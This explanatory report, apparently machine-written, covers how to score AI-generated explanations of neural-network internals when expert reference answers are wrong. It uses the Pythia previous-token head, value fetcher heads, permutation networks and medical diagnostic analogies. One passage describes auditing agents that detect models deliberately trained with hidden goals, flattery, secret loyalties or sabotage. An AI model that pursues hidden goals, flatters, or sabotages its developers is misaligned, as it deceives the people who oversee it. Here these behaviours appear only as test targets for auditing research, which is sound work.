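# Scoring AI-Generated Explanations of Models When Expert Reference Answers Are Wrong

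## What is being scored and how reference answers are used

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Human researchers have mostly done this work by hand, which is slow. To test an AI system at it, evaluators usually give the system a network that experts have already analyzed and count how often its explanations match the experts' explanations. This method assumes the experts are correct, so where they are wrong, a correct explanation from the system is marked wrong.

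In 2024, Tigges and colleagues described one attention head (a small component, explained below) in the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that at each word it picks up information from the word just before. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had an AI agent analyze the same head, and the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. The researchers then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The agent therefore seems right, and the published label seems wrong or at least too simple. Haklay and colleagues only question the label, since the 2024 analysis concerned one narrow task and a head can behave differently on general text. But the published label was the reference answer, and an explanation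 of this head earned credit only if it matched, so an accurate explanation that differed from the label was marked wrong.

### Heads, MLPs and circuits

The models being explained are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It holds a list of numbers for each token position, and two kinds of component update those numbers layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token so far and copies information mostly from the tokens with high weights. A head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is high. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so head (9,9) is head 9 in layer 9.

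A circuit is a sub-network of heads and MLPs that contributes to a particular behavior, roughly as defined in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). The best-known example comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model is given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to the store, and must then complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from "John". The "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

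Studying a circuit takes two steps. The first is localization, which means finding the components that matter for the task, and existing algorithms now do much of this. The second is explanation, which means saying what each component does. People still do most of this work, and it is where the scoring problem arises.

### What the systems produce

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. It receives 20 example prompts for a task and takes the circuit's components one at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses that would explain them, and picks the next experiments. It has three main tools:

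- attention patterns, which list the tokens that a head attends to;
- the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into next-token predictions;
- activation patching, which swaps a component's output for the output it has on a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes.

The average component took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. Claude then clusters the components by function and writes one description per cluster.

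The agent writes its explanation in prose. For head (9,9) in GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, the agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name as the recipient. The experts' description is much the same, but the agent adds that the head does not activate for companies, that it favors the first-mentioned candidate when there are several, and that removing it lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16. The expert description in the answer key includes none of these additions. Each is a *claim*, a single statement about a model that can be true or false, and one verdict on the whole explanation leaves these additions unchecked.

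Auditing systems, by contrast, examine a whole model from the outside, sometimes with interpretability tools as well, for behavior that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such systems from 2025, with very different outputs. One investigates a model and names its hidden goal. Another writes and runs a test for a behavior that a researcher specifies. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations and passes the worrying ones to a human reviewer. Anthropic scored all three on models that researchers had trained to show a bad behavior. The investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many parallel runs. The test-writing agent's tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs, and the conversational agent found 7 of 10 planted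 behaviors.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, scaled this up to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Their investigator probes a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten predictions about the behavior. A language model checks whether any of the ten captures it, so nine can be wrong without affecting the result. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

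When a behavior is planted, the people who wrote the answer key also trained the model, so they know at least one thing that is true of it. Nobody has that assurance about an ordinary model, where the natural comparison for an auditing system is whatever a human team found. That comparison raises the same difficulty as the Pythia head.

### Replication-based evaluation

Replication-based evaluation scores a system by whether it reproduces published findings. Evaluators also use it for AI agents in machine learning and astrophysics. It is appealing because experts have already produced the findings used for comparison.

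Haklay and colleagues assembled their answer key from six published circuit analyses. Two concern IOI, in GPT-2 small (18 heads) and Pythia-160M (14 heads). The other tasks are completing a date range with a later year (8 heads and 4 MLPs), predicting the last letter of an acronym (8 heads), recalling the color of an object (27 heads), and tracking which object is in which box (64 heads). The key has 143 components in total, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven functional groups per circuit. Building the key involved some selection, since it includes 18 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues published for GPT-2 small.

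Another language model, GPT-5, judges the agent's explanations. It reads one explanation alongside the expert descriptions for that circuit and picks the description that fits best. Haklay and colleagues then compute three accuracies.

*Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose explanation the judge matches to the group where the experts put that component.

*Cluster functionality accuracy* does the same with the descriptions of the agent's clusters. If the agent forms $m$ clusters, and $r_j$ of the $n_j$ components in cluster $j$ belong to the expert group that the judge picks for that cluster, then

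$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1} + \frac{r_2}{n_2} + \cdots + \frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

The score is the share of correct components within each cluster, averaged over clusters. Every cluster counts equally, whatever its size. If an agent makes one cluster of ten heads with nine correct and another with a single wrong head, it scores (0.9 + 0)/2 = 45%, although 9 of the 11 heads are correct.

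*Component assignment accuracy* pairs the agent's clusters one to one with the experts' groups so that as many components as possible match, then reports the share that do. It uses neither the judge nor the descriptions, so an agent can score well by grouping the right heads together even if it describes their function wrongly.

These numbers mean little unless we know what a lazy answer would score, which varies a lot by task. The date-range circuit has only two expert descriptions to choose from. In the box-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 entries have the same label, "value fetcher", so a system that described every head as a value fetcher would score about 63% on component functionality.

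For comparison, Haklay and colleagues also ran a "one-shot" version, in which the same Claude model gets the results of a fixed batch of experiments and writes its explanation in a single pass, without being able to run more. They ran the component analysis three times for each task and clustered each run five times. Both versions were competitive with the human analyses, though neither consistently matched them. The agent ran extra experiments but had no consistent advantage over the one-shot version.

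That last result is hard to interpret. The extra experiments may be useless, or they may sometimes have led the agent to a better answer than the published one, which then lowered its score. Claude may also have relied on memorization, since it had evidently seen at least one of the published circuits in training. A score whose maximum is full agreement with the experts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise its hypotheses a key advantage, but they note that their evaluation cannot reward it.

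### The medical counterpart

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a new diagnostic test might be better than the test they have to judge it by, and their terms are useful here. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls the new test the *index test* and the benchmark the *reference standard*. A reference standard that is never wrong is a *gold standard*, and few of these exist.

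Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Ai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of chest CT and RT-PCR testing for coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, compared chest CT scans, the index test, with PCR throat swabs, the reference standard, in 1,014 patients in Wuhan. The results fit in a two-by-two table:

| | PCR positive | PCR negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CT positive** | 580 | 308 | 888 |
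| **CT negative** | 21 | 105 | 126 |
| **Total** | 601 | 413 | 1,014 |

*Sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease for whom the test is positive, is 580/601, or 97%. *Specificity*, the share of people without the disease for whom the test is negative, is 105/413, or 25%. *Prevalence*, the share of the whole group that has the disease, is 601/1,014, or 59%. The *agreement rate*, the share of patients for whom the two tests give the same result, is 685/1,014, or 68%.

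The first three figures take the PCR result as the truth about each patient. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) write in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that this method assumes a perfect reference standard and so attributes every disagreement to the index test, here the CT scan. But throat swabs miss infections. Ai and colleagues went back to the 308 patients with a positive scan and a negative swab, and judged 147 of them highly likely to have COVID-19 and another 103 probable cases. If that is right, the specificity of 25% reflects errors in the swabs more than errors in the scans. I would give the re-review limited weight, however, because it relied partly on the CT scans themselves and did not cover patients with a negative scan and a positive swab.

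In medicine, a further check like this, which decides which result is right when two tests disagree, is called a *resolver test*. This report uses the term *arbiter* instead. The *system under test* is the AI whose explanations or findings are being scored, and it corresponds to the index test. The *reference answer* is the expert's explanation or finding, and it corresponds to the reference standard. Claims correspond to patients, and true claims to patients with the disease. Sensitivity is then the share of true claims that the system calls true, specificity is the share of false claims that it calls false, and prevalence is the share of claims in the test set that are true.

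Sheshadri and colleagues count a success when any of ten predictions is right, which measures something like sensitivity but not specificity. Measuring specificity also requires testing models with nothing wrong with them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. Two benign models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but the same design could be used with more benign models to estimate it.

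The parallel is closest where the medical reference standard is an expert's opinion. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference answers either came from people reading the same images as the AI or had an origin the reviewers could not establish. Dental X-rays miss most of this disease. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when scored against experts reading the same images, but 47.9% when scored against a blinded reading of three-dimensional scans. Circuit analysis has a similar problem, because the experts relied on much the same kinds of evidence as the agent, namely attention patterns and patching experiments. The dental case also shows that a faulty reference can make a system look better than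 it is, as well as worse.

The comparison with medical testing is weaker in other respects. An interpretability agent writes a paragraph instead of giving a yes or no as a CT scan does, so sensitivity and specificity have no meaning until someone breaks the paragraph into claims. As a partial solution in medicine, Pavlou and colleagues recommend giving results that are neither positive nor negative their own row in the table instead of dropping them. Khan and colleagues similarly grade explanations as incorrect, partially correct or correct.

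The judge that compares the system's explanation with the reference answer also makes mistakes. Khan and colleagues compared their language-model judges with human raters on 68 component descriptions and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Two humans rating the same descriptions reached 0.83. The models came close to that, which is reassuring for grading against a known answer. But the GPT-5 judge in the six-task study had to pick one expert description from a list, and as Haklay and colleagues describe the task, "none of these" was not an option. Even if an explanation is unlike anything the experts wrote, the judge has to match it to one of their descriptions, and it will sometimes pick the right one by luck.

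A component can have more than one correct description, whereas a patient either has an infection or does not. In the box-tracking circuit, head (11,23) appears in the answer key under three labels and head (12,23) under two, so the 64 entries cover 61 distinct heads. Even when a head has a single job, two people can describe it at different levels of detail and both be right. "Copies the recipient's name" and "promotes whichever person is not acting" may be the same finding in different words, or they may lead to different predictions about an untested sentence.

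## How expert explanations have turned out to be wrong

Researchers have re-tested a small number of published explanations of model internals and seldom found one that was entirely false. More often, the experts had described something real but left out part of the mechanism, tested it on only one kind of sentence, or given a group of components a label that does not fit every member.

### The previous-token head

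Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) labeled head (2,6) of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, a study of how circuits form during training. They used 70 IOI sentences. To follow the IOI circuit through training, they counted a head as part of it if the head scored above 10% on a test of its supposed function and removing it made the model worse at the task. A head can meet both criteria and still do other things most of the time.

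In this circuit, the label refers to a narrow job. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head should record at "went", the word after the first "John", that the preceding word was "John". When "John" appears again, later heads called induction heads use that record to detect the repetition.

Haklay and colleagues measured the 42% on general text, so it tests a broader claim than the circuit needs, namely that the head attends to the previous token wherever it is. The figure does not clearly refute even that broader claim. If a head spread its attention at random over a 100-token passage, the previous token would get the most attention about 1% of the time, so head (2,6) does tend to attend one token back.

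A direct test of the narrow claim would use IOI sentences, measure attention at the word after the first "John", and check whether removing the head stops the induction heads from detecting the repetition. The agent ran only part of this test, but its experiments started from IOI prompts, so their mixed results are some evidence against the narrow claim too.

Attention is also an unreliable guide to function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) measured where heads attend during training and, separately, how much accuracy the model loses without them. Early in Pythia's training, some heads already attended to the previous token but did not yet have the matching function. In OLMo 1B, another language model, heads that attend to the marker at the beginning of a text had almost no such attention pattern early in training, yet disabling them cut accuracy by 6.1 standard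 deviations relative to matched control heads. So head (2,6)'s low attention score does not prove whether it has the previous-token function, and a high score would not have either.

Labels can also become wrong as a model trains, so an answer key that names a head but not the training stage can be correct for only some checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues found that head (4,6) of Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Head (5,9), the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12", lost that behavior toward the end of training, while head (11,0) gained it.

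### The value fetcher heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. The model reads seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and must then complete "Box F contains the". It gets 66% right, compared with 14% by chance.

The researchers first looked for the attention heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, and found that these attend mainly to the correct object. They then patched the outputs of this group of heads from one prompt into another, and checked whether the model now named the object those outputs should carry. They concluded that the group fetches the correct object, and called its members "value fetcher" heads.

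That experiment tests what the heads do together. The answer key for the agent needed a label for each head, so all 40 heads in the group got this one. The agent and the one-shot version both disagreed with it for several heads. Haklay and colleagues then tested each of the 40 heads separately on 500 prompts. Four of them had also co-written the original paper, so they were partly re-examining their own work. They ran three tests:

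- Attention: how often the head attends most to the correct object. For a value fetcher this should be high.
- Logit lens: how often the head's output, converted into a next-token prediction, puts a wrong object from the prompt first. This should be low.
- Counterfactual patching: how often the correct object becomes at least 1% more likely when the head's value comes from a different prompt. This should also be low, because removing a helpful head should not help.

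The results differ widely between heads, as these six show:

| Head | Attends most to correct object | Puts a wrong object first | Patching helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (18,3) | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| (15,5) | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| (14,13) | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| (21,0) | 22% | 47% | 17% |
| (21,25) | 20% | 62% | 15% |
| (24,5) | 17% | 66% | 18% |

Head (18,3) fits the label well. Heads (21,0), (21,25) and (24,5) fit it worst, and are the only heads that rank among the ten worst on all three tests. Head (14,13) almost never attends most to the correct object, but it does not promote wrong objects either, so it probably has some other function.

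The number of heads that fail depends on the pass mark, which Haklay and colleagues did not set. They highlighted the ten worst heads on each test, which would single out ten heads even if all 40 were fine. Head (15,5) is among the ten worst for patching but has the best attention score. If a value fetcher must attend most to the correct object in at least half of the prompts, 28 of the 40 heads fail. If a head fails only when it puts a wrong object first in more than half of the prompts, five fail. The label does best on the patching test, where patching helped in only 18% of prompts even for the worst head.

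Some of these failures may come from the model's mistakes. Llama-7B outputs a wrong object about a third of the time. If earlier heads point to the wrong box, a head that copies whatever they point to will copy a wrong object, but "value fetcher" is still a fair name for it. This hardly explains head (24,5), though, which promotes a wrong object about twice as often as the model outputs one.

The same circuit has a group called "structure reader" heads. Prakash and colleagues say they could not establish what these heads do, so they named the group after its attention pattern. This label has the same weight in the answer key as any other, so an agent loses marks for disagreeing with their guess.

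### The dispute over group multiplication

Nobody fully understands how a large language model works, so there is room for doubt in both of these cases. But experts have also disagreed about networks small enough to test on every possible input.

The network's task is to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five items. There are 120 such permutations. Given permutations $a$ and $b$, the network must output the single permutation $ab$ that has the same effect as applying both. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group, and the operation multiplication. The network has one hidden layer and only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

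Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that the network solves the task by multiplying matrices. It is possible to assign each permutation $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Such an assignment is called a representation. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

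$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest for the right answer, $c = ab$.

They had four pieces of evidence:

- The formula, applied to two representations, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores.
- The input and output weights looked like lookup tables for the matrices.
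- The hidden neurons contained the product $\rho(ab)$, and the researchers could recover the matrices from them almost exactly.
- When they deleted the $\rho(ab)$ part for the main representation, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that the neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations with something in common, such as the 24 permutations that put item 5 in first place. Each of the two inputs adds a number to the neuron, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the set. So if the neuron for this example set fires, item 5 is not in first place. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of item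 and place, and together they identify the permutation. Across 228 networks, more than 99.2% of neurons showed the coset pattern at least to some degree, and most showed it almost perfectly.

Stander and colleagues then re-examined the earlier evidence. The output scores did correlate with the trace formula, but the researchers proved that counting shared cosets gives the same correlation. The deletion experiments fit both accounts. The researchers could not find the lookup tables or the matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which only records whether a permutation is even or odd. When they replaced the network's activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. The coset account explains this, because the neuron can then signal every permutation outside its set, but the matrix account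 does not predict it.

A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, held the earlier accounts to a stricter standard. They argue that anyone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
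2. For each input, calculate a minimum for the margin by which the idealized network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.

Wherever the margin is larger than the difference, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which this holds:

$$\text{guaranteed accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with margin} > \text{difference}}{14{,}400}$$

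Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, whose true accuracy averaged 100%. The coset account guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for all of them. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, and it doesn't explain how the network carries out the multiplication. Their own account combines the two: the network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices $\rho(g)$ only swap these vectors among themselves. For about half of the networks, this account guaranteed close to 100% accuracy, in a third of the time that testing every input takes. For the rest, it guaranteed 0%. Wu and colleagues say that they understand only about half of the networks.

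Both earlier teams' observations held up. All 100 networks had the coset pattern and the weight pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had linked to representations. But neither team had explained the whole computation, though both claimed to. The matrix multiplication step is the most doubtful part, since Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the evidence for it and Wu and colleagues replaced it with something more specific. The coset account is incomplete. It does not explain why the network uses the particular numbers it does, and it leaves out one set of parameters entirely. Wu and colleagues point out that a guarantee of 0% does not refute the account, because their calculation may have been too pessimistic.

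They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to confirm the coset account, this time on a network where that account cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these experiments was therefore only weak evidence that an explanation was right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

An evaluator using an answer key based on the first paper would have marked down a system that described cosets, and one using a key based on the second would have marked down a system that described representations. Neither evaluator would have given credit for the fuller account.

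### Faulty experiments and narrow labels

Some published labels may rest on an experiment that does not measure what researchers think it does. Researchers often test whether an attention head matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and seeing what changes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two versions of this experiment. The heads in a layer send their outputs through a shared projection, which mixes them. The correct version removes a head before the projection, while the naive version does so afterward, when the numbers no longer belong to a single head. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a copying task, the two versions gave almost unrelated results, with a correlation of 0.057. Anyone who used the naive version would therefore have picked out more or less arbitrary heads. The comparison does not show how many published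 labels depend on the naive version.

Even a sound ablation supports only part of a head's label. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that the well-known head roles, including the name movers, all rest on the same three kinds of evidence. Probes show that some information is present in the model, patching shows that it affects the output, and ablation shows that the head is needed. The paper adds a harder test, whether researchers can extract a head's supposed function and reuse it elsewhere, and its title indicates that a role can fail this test after passing the others.

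A label can also be too narrow. Wang and colleagues described "duplicate-token" heads in the IOI circuit, which attend to repeated names. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes heads that detect whether a token of any kind has appeared before. These heads attended to repeated tokens that are not names 2.8 times as strongly as other duplicate-token heads did. A system that studied such a head on varied text and reported this general function would be right, but its explanation might not match a label written for names.

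Agents may help find errors in expert explanations. Khan and colleagues ran their agent on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components, including some that are causally redundant. They suggest using agents to stress-test published analyses and look for mechanisms that the experts missed.

### Four kinds of defect

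These cases call for different corrections, so it helps to name what is wrong with a reference answer before rescoring anything.

A reference answer is *false*, and should be replaced, if it is wrong about the model even for the inputs and model version that the experts studied. Two possible examples are the claim that the permutation network contains lookup tables for its matrices and the description of head (24,5) as "fetches the correct object".

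An expert explanation is *incomplete* if it is true but leaves out something a good explanation would include. Both early accounts of the permutation networks are incomplete, and the matrix account may also be false. The expert description of name mover (9,9) is also incomplete if the agent's additions to it are right. An evaluator should keep an incomplete answer and add the missing findings to it, since otherwise a system gets no credit for reporting them.

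An *ambiguous* answer is true on one reading and false on another, and the experts did not say which they meant. "Previous-token head" may refer to one position in IOI sentences or to text in general. "Value fetcher" may describe 40 heads together or each of them alone. The evaluator has to write down which inputs, training stage and components the claim covers, and then test that version. If head (2,6) did not match its label even on IOI sentences, the label would be false rather than ambiguous.

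Finally, the reference may be *one of several valid answers*. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that researchers get different circuits from the same model when they use different inputs, although the circuits share a core. In most cases, the parts shared by at least three circuits were enough for 95% of the full circuit's accuracy. A system that reports one of these circuits can be right even if the answer key contains another. The remedy is a key that accepts more than one answer, which requires a way to tell valid alternatives from mistakes.

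In these cases, incomplete and ambiguous answers are more common than plainly false ones, but nobody has measured how common each kind is overall. None of these studies gives an error rate, because none re-tested a random sample of published explanations. Haklay and colleagues present head (2,6) as an example and do not report the same check for the other 13 heads in its circuit. Their test of the value fetchers comes closest to a count, because it covers every head in the group. It found 5 to 28 doubtful labels out of 40, depending on the pass mark, but they chose that group because the AI systems had disagreed with its label. Labels that nobody had reason to question could be better than these, or they could contain mistakes that the AI systems share.

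## Turning an explanation into claims that can be checked

A description of an attention head can be right about which tokens the head attends to and wrong about what it does with the information from those tokens. Fair scoring therefore starts by splitting each description into claims and judging them one at a time.

### Splitting the text

Fact-checkers already split text this way, usually with a language model. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets two requirements that also apply here. If the source text is true, every extracted claim must be true (entailment), and the claims must capture everything checkable in the text and nothing else (coverage). For example, the agent's remark that head (9,9)'s specialization "makes evolutionary sense" should not become a claim.

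Each claim must also make sense by itself. "It copies the name forward" fails because a reader can't tell which head or which name is meant. Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found 13 that needed outside context and one that misstated the source. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 passages, and fixing them barely changed the scores.

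Descriptions of attention heads may be harder to split into claims, because their meaning depends so much on the conditions they state. *MedScore* (2025) lists dropping a condition from the original sentence as an error. For example, "In IOI sentences, this head attends to the previous token" becomes a much broader claim without "In IOI sentences." *TriQua* (2026) reports the opposite error, where the splitter adds context that the source does not contain.

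Splitting an explanation into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but an evaluator could also extract "California exists". A workable rule for model explanations is to stop when a single experiment can settle the claim. The evaluator should also delete reworded duplicates, since a finding that appears three times would otherwise count three times.

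### One head, two descriptions

According to the answer key that Haklay and colleagues used, name movers such as head (9,9) attend to the recipient's name and copy it. Earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

Apart from the additions mentioned earlier, the agent's description differs mainly in its conclusion that the head carries structural information rather than the name's identity. The agent concluded this because swapping in the head's output from another prompt did not transfer that prompt's name.

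A judge comparing the two texts as wholes could easily call them a match. A list of claims brings out the differences:

| Claim about head (9,9) at the final "to" of an IOI sentence | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It attends most to the recipient's name | True | True |
| 2. Its output, converted by the logit lens, puts the recipient's name first | True | True |
| 3. Swapping in its output from a prompt with other names makes that prompt's recipient more likely | True | False |
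| 4. Disabling the S-inhibition heads makes it attend more to the repeated name | True | Not stated |
| 5. If there are several possible recipients, it attends most to the first one mentioned | Not stated | True |
| 6. If companies replace the people, it no longer attends mainly to the recipient | Not stated | True |
| 7. Removing it makes the right name at least 5 percentage points less likely | Not stated | True |
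| 8. It attends most to the repeated name | False | False |

Some of these entries are inferences. For example, the experts wrote "copy", and claim 3 is what copying would imply in an experiment. An evaluator should write down such inferences because another reader might dispute them.

Claim 3 is the only direct contradiction, and the agent's evidence on it is mixed. The logit lens recovered the recipient's name from the head's output with a probability near 1, so the output seems to carry the name. The swap may have failed because the other name movers were still copying the original name. Swapping all of them together would test that.

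### Adding false claims

Pooling the claims from both texts can give the system credit for findings the experts missed. But most claims in either text are probably true, so a pooled list can measure sensitivity but is a poor measure of specificity. If a list has 30 true claims and 10 false ones, a system that answers "true" every time has 75% accuracy, with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

A free-text explanation rarely mentions what an attention head does not do, so the evaluator has to add false claims to the list and ask the system for a verdict on every item. The list gives the system hints, so the evaluator should also record separately which claims the system made before seeing it.

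Good false claims change one detail of a real claim, as claim 8 does. Absurd claims are easy to reject, so they inflate specificity. Even a claim that changes only one detail needs testing, because it may turn out to be true. Someone who knew only the IOI research might invent "head (9,9) copies capital letters when the model completes an acronym" as a false claim. But the answer key for the acronym task lists head (9,9) as a "letter mover" that does this. If that analysis is right, the claim is true, and the agent was wrong to call the head specialized for human names. Claim 6 could still be true, because it covers only sentences of the IOI form.

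### Fixing the inputs and the pass mark

Suppose an attention head attends most to the previous token in 42% of general-text examples. It qualifies as a previous-token head if the pass mark is ten times what random attention would give, but not if the pass mark is half of the examples. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the 42% is deciding whether to score the system or the expert as correct.

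*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out what to declare beforehand: the inputs, the questions that an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. For $n$ questions, the error of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{error}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(a_i, e_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the network's actual answer to question $i$, $e_i$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. If $D$ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the error is the share of wrong predictions. Once these choices are fixed, which explanation has the lowest error is a fact about the network. The choices themselves remain a matter of judgment, so the evaluator has to report them.

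The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis appeared to show meaningful activity. The equivalent check here runs the same measurement on networks with random weights. If the real network scores higher than 20 randomized ones, the chance of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. This is a minimum requirement, because a head can easily score higher than random networks even if its label is wrong.

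The rule that turns measurements into claims should also be held constant. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used published code to convert circuits into statements for regulators, rather than a language model, whose own variation would have affected the results. Mahale also tested other cut-offs and found that halving or doubling all the size limits changed the main result, a disagreement rate of 73%, by less than two percentage points. Evaluators can test their pass marks in the same way.

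### Claims that are partly true

A claim that seems partly true usually needs more work before it can be checked. If it joins two statements, the evaluator can split it and check each one. If it holds for only some inputs, the evaluator can compare the share of inputs where it holds with the pass mark.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites the dispute over the permutation networks as a reason to develop auditing standards. Splitting the explanation into separate claims would have helped in that case, because a system could then get credit for the coset pattern however the claim about matrix multiplication was judged.

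Some claims will stay unclear, for instance because two agreed tests give opposite results. These belong in a separate "undecided" row. Half marks would make sensitivity and specificity harder to interpret, because both measures require a true-or-false verdict on each claim. Two-level scores also make it easier to rank systems (see the section on latent class analysis).

Yes-or-no verdicts seem workable for this kind of research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent assess 30 pieces of interpretability research with yes-or-no checklists. It agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could read only the report, or could see the code but not run it. Only one expert assessed each piece, so the study did not measure how often two experts would agree. Still, the drop suggests that anyone judging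 whether a claim is true should run experiments and not just read the explanation.

### When several explanations fit the same network

Two explanations of a network can conflict and still pass every test, a problem that has no counterpart in medical testing.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a behavior can meet the usual standards. They applied an idea from statistics, where a quantity is *identifiable* if the data can determine a single value for it. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behavior at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

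The researchers used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched for explanations in two directions.

1. **From circuit to algorithm.** They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the logical steps that its neurons could consistently represent. There were 536 such readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
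2. **From algorithm to circuit.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied those neurons' values from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

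These counts overstate the problem for scoring. The same algorithm in slightly different neurons counts as a rival explanation, and the first search did not exclude circuits with unnecessary parts. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, which provide little evidence for telling algorithms apart. But the most important finding, that two different algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly, does not depend on the counts.

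Looser matching rules make this worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if researchers can translate between the two in any way they choose. With flexible translations, even random networks scored over 80% on the copying test. The evaluator therefore also needs to fix the permitted translations in advance.

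### Replies to the identifiability result

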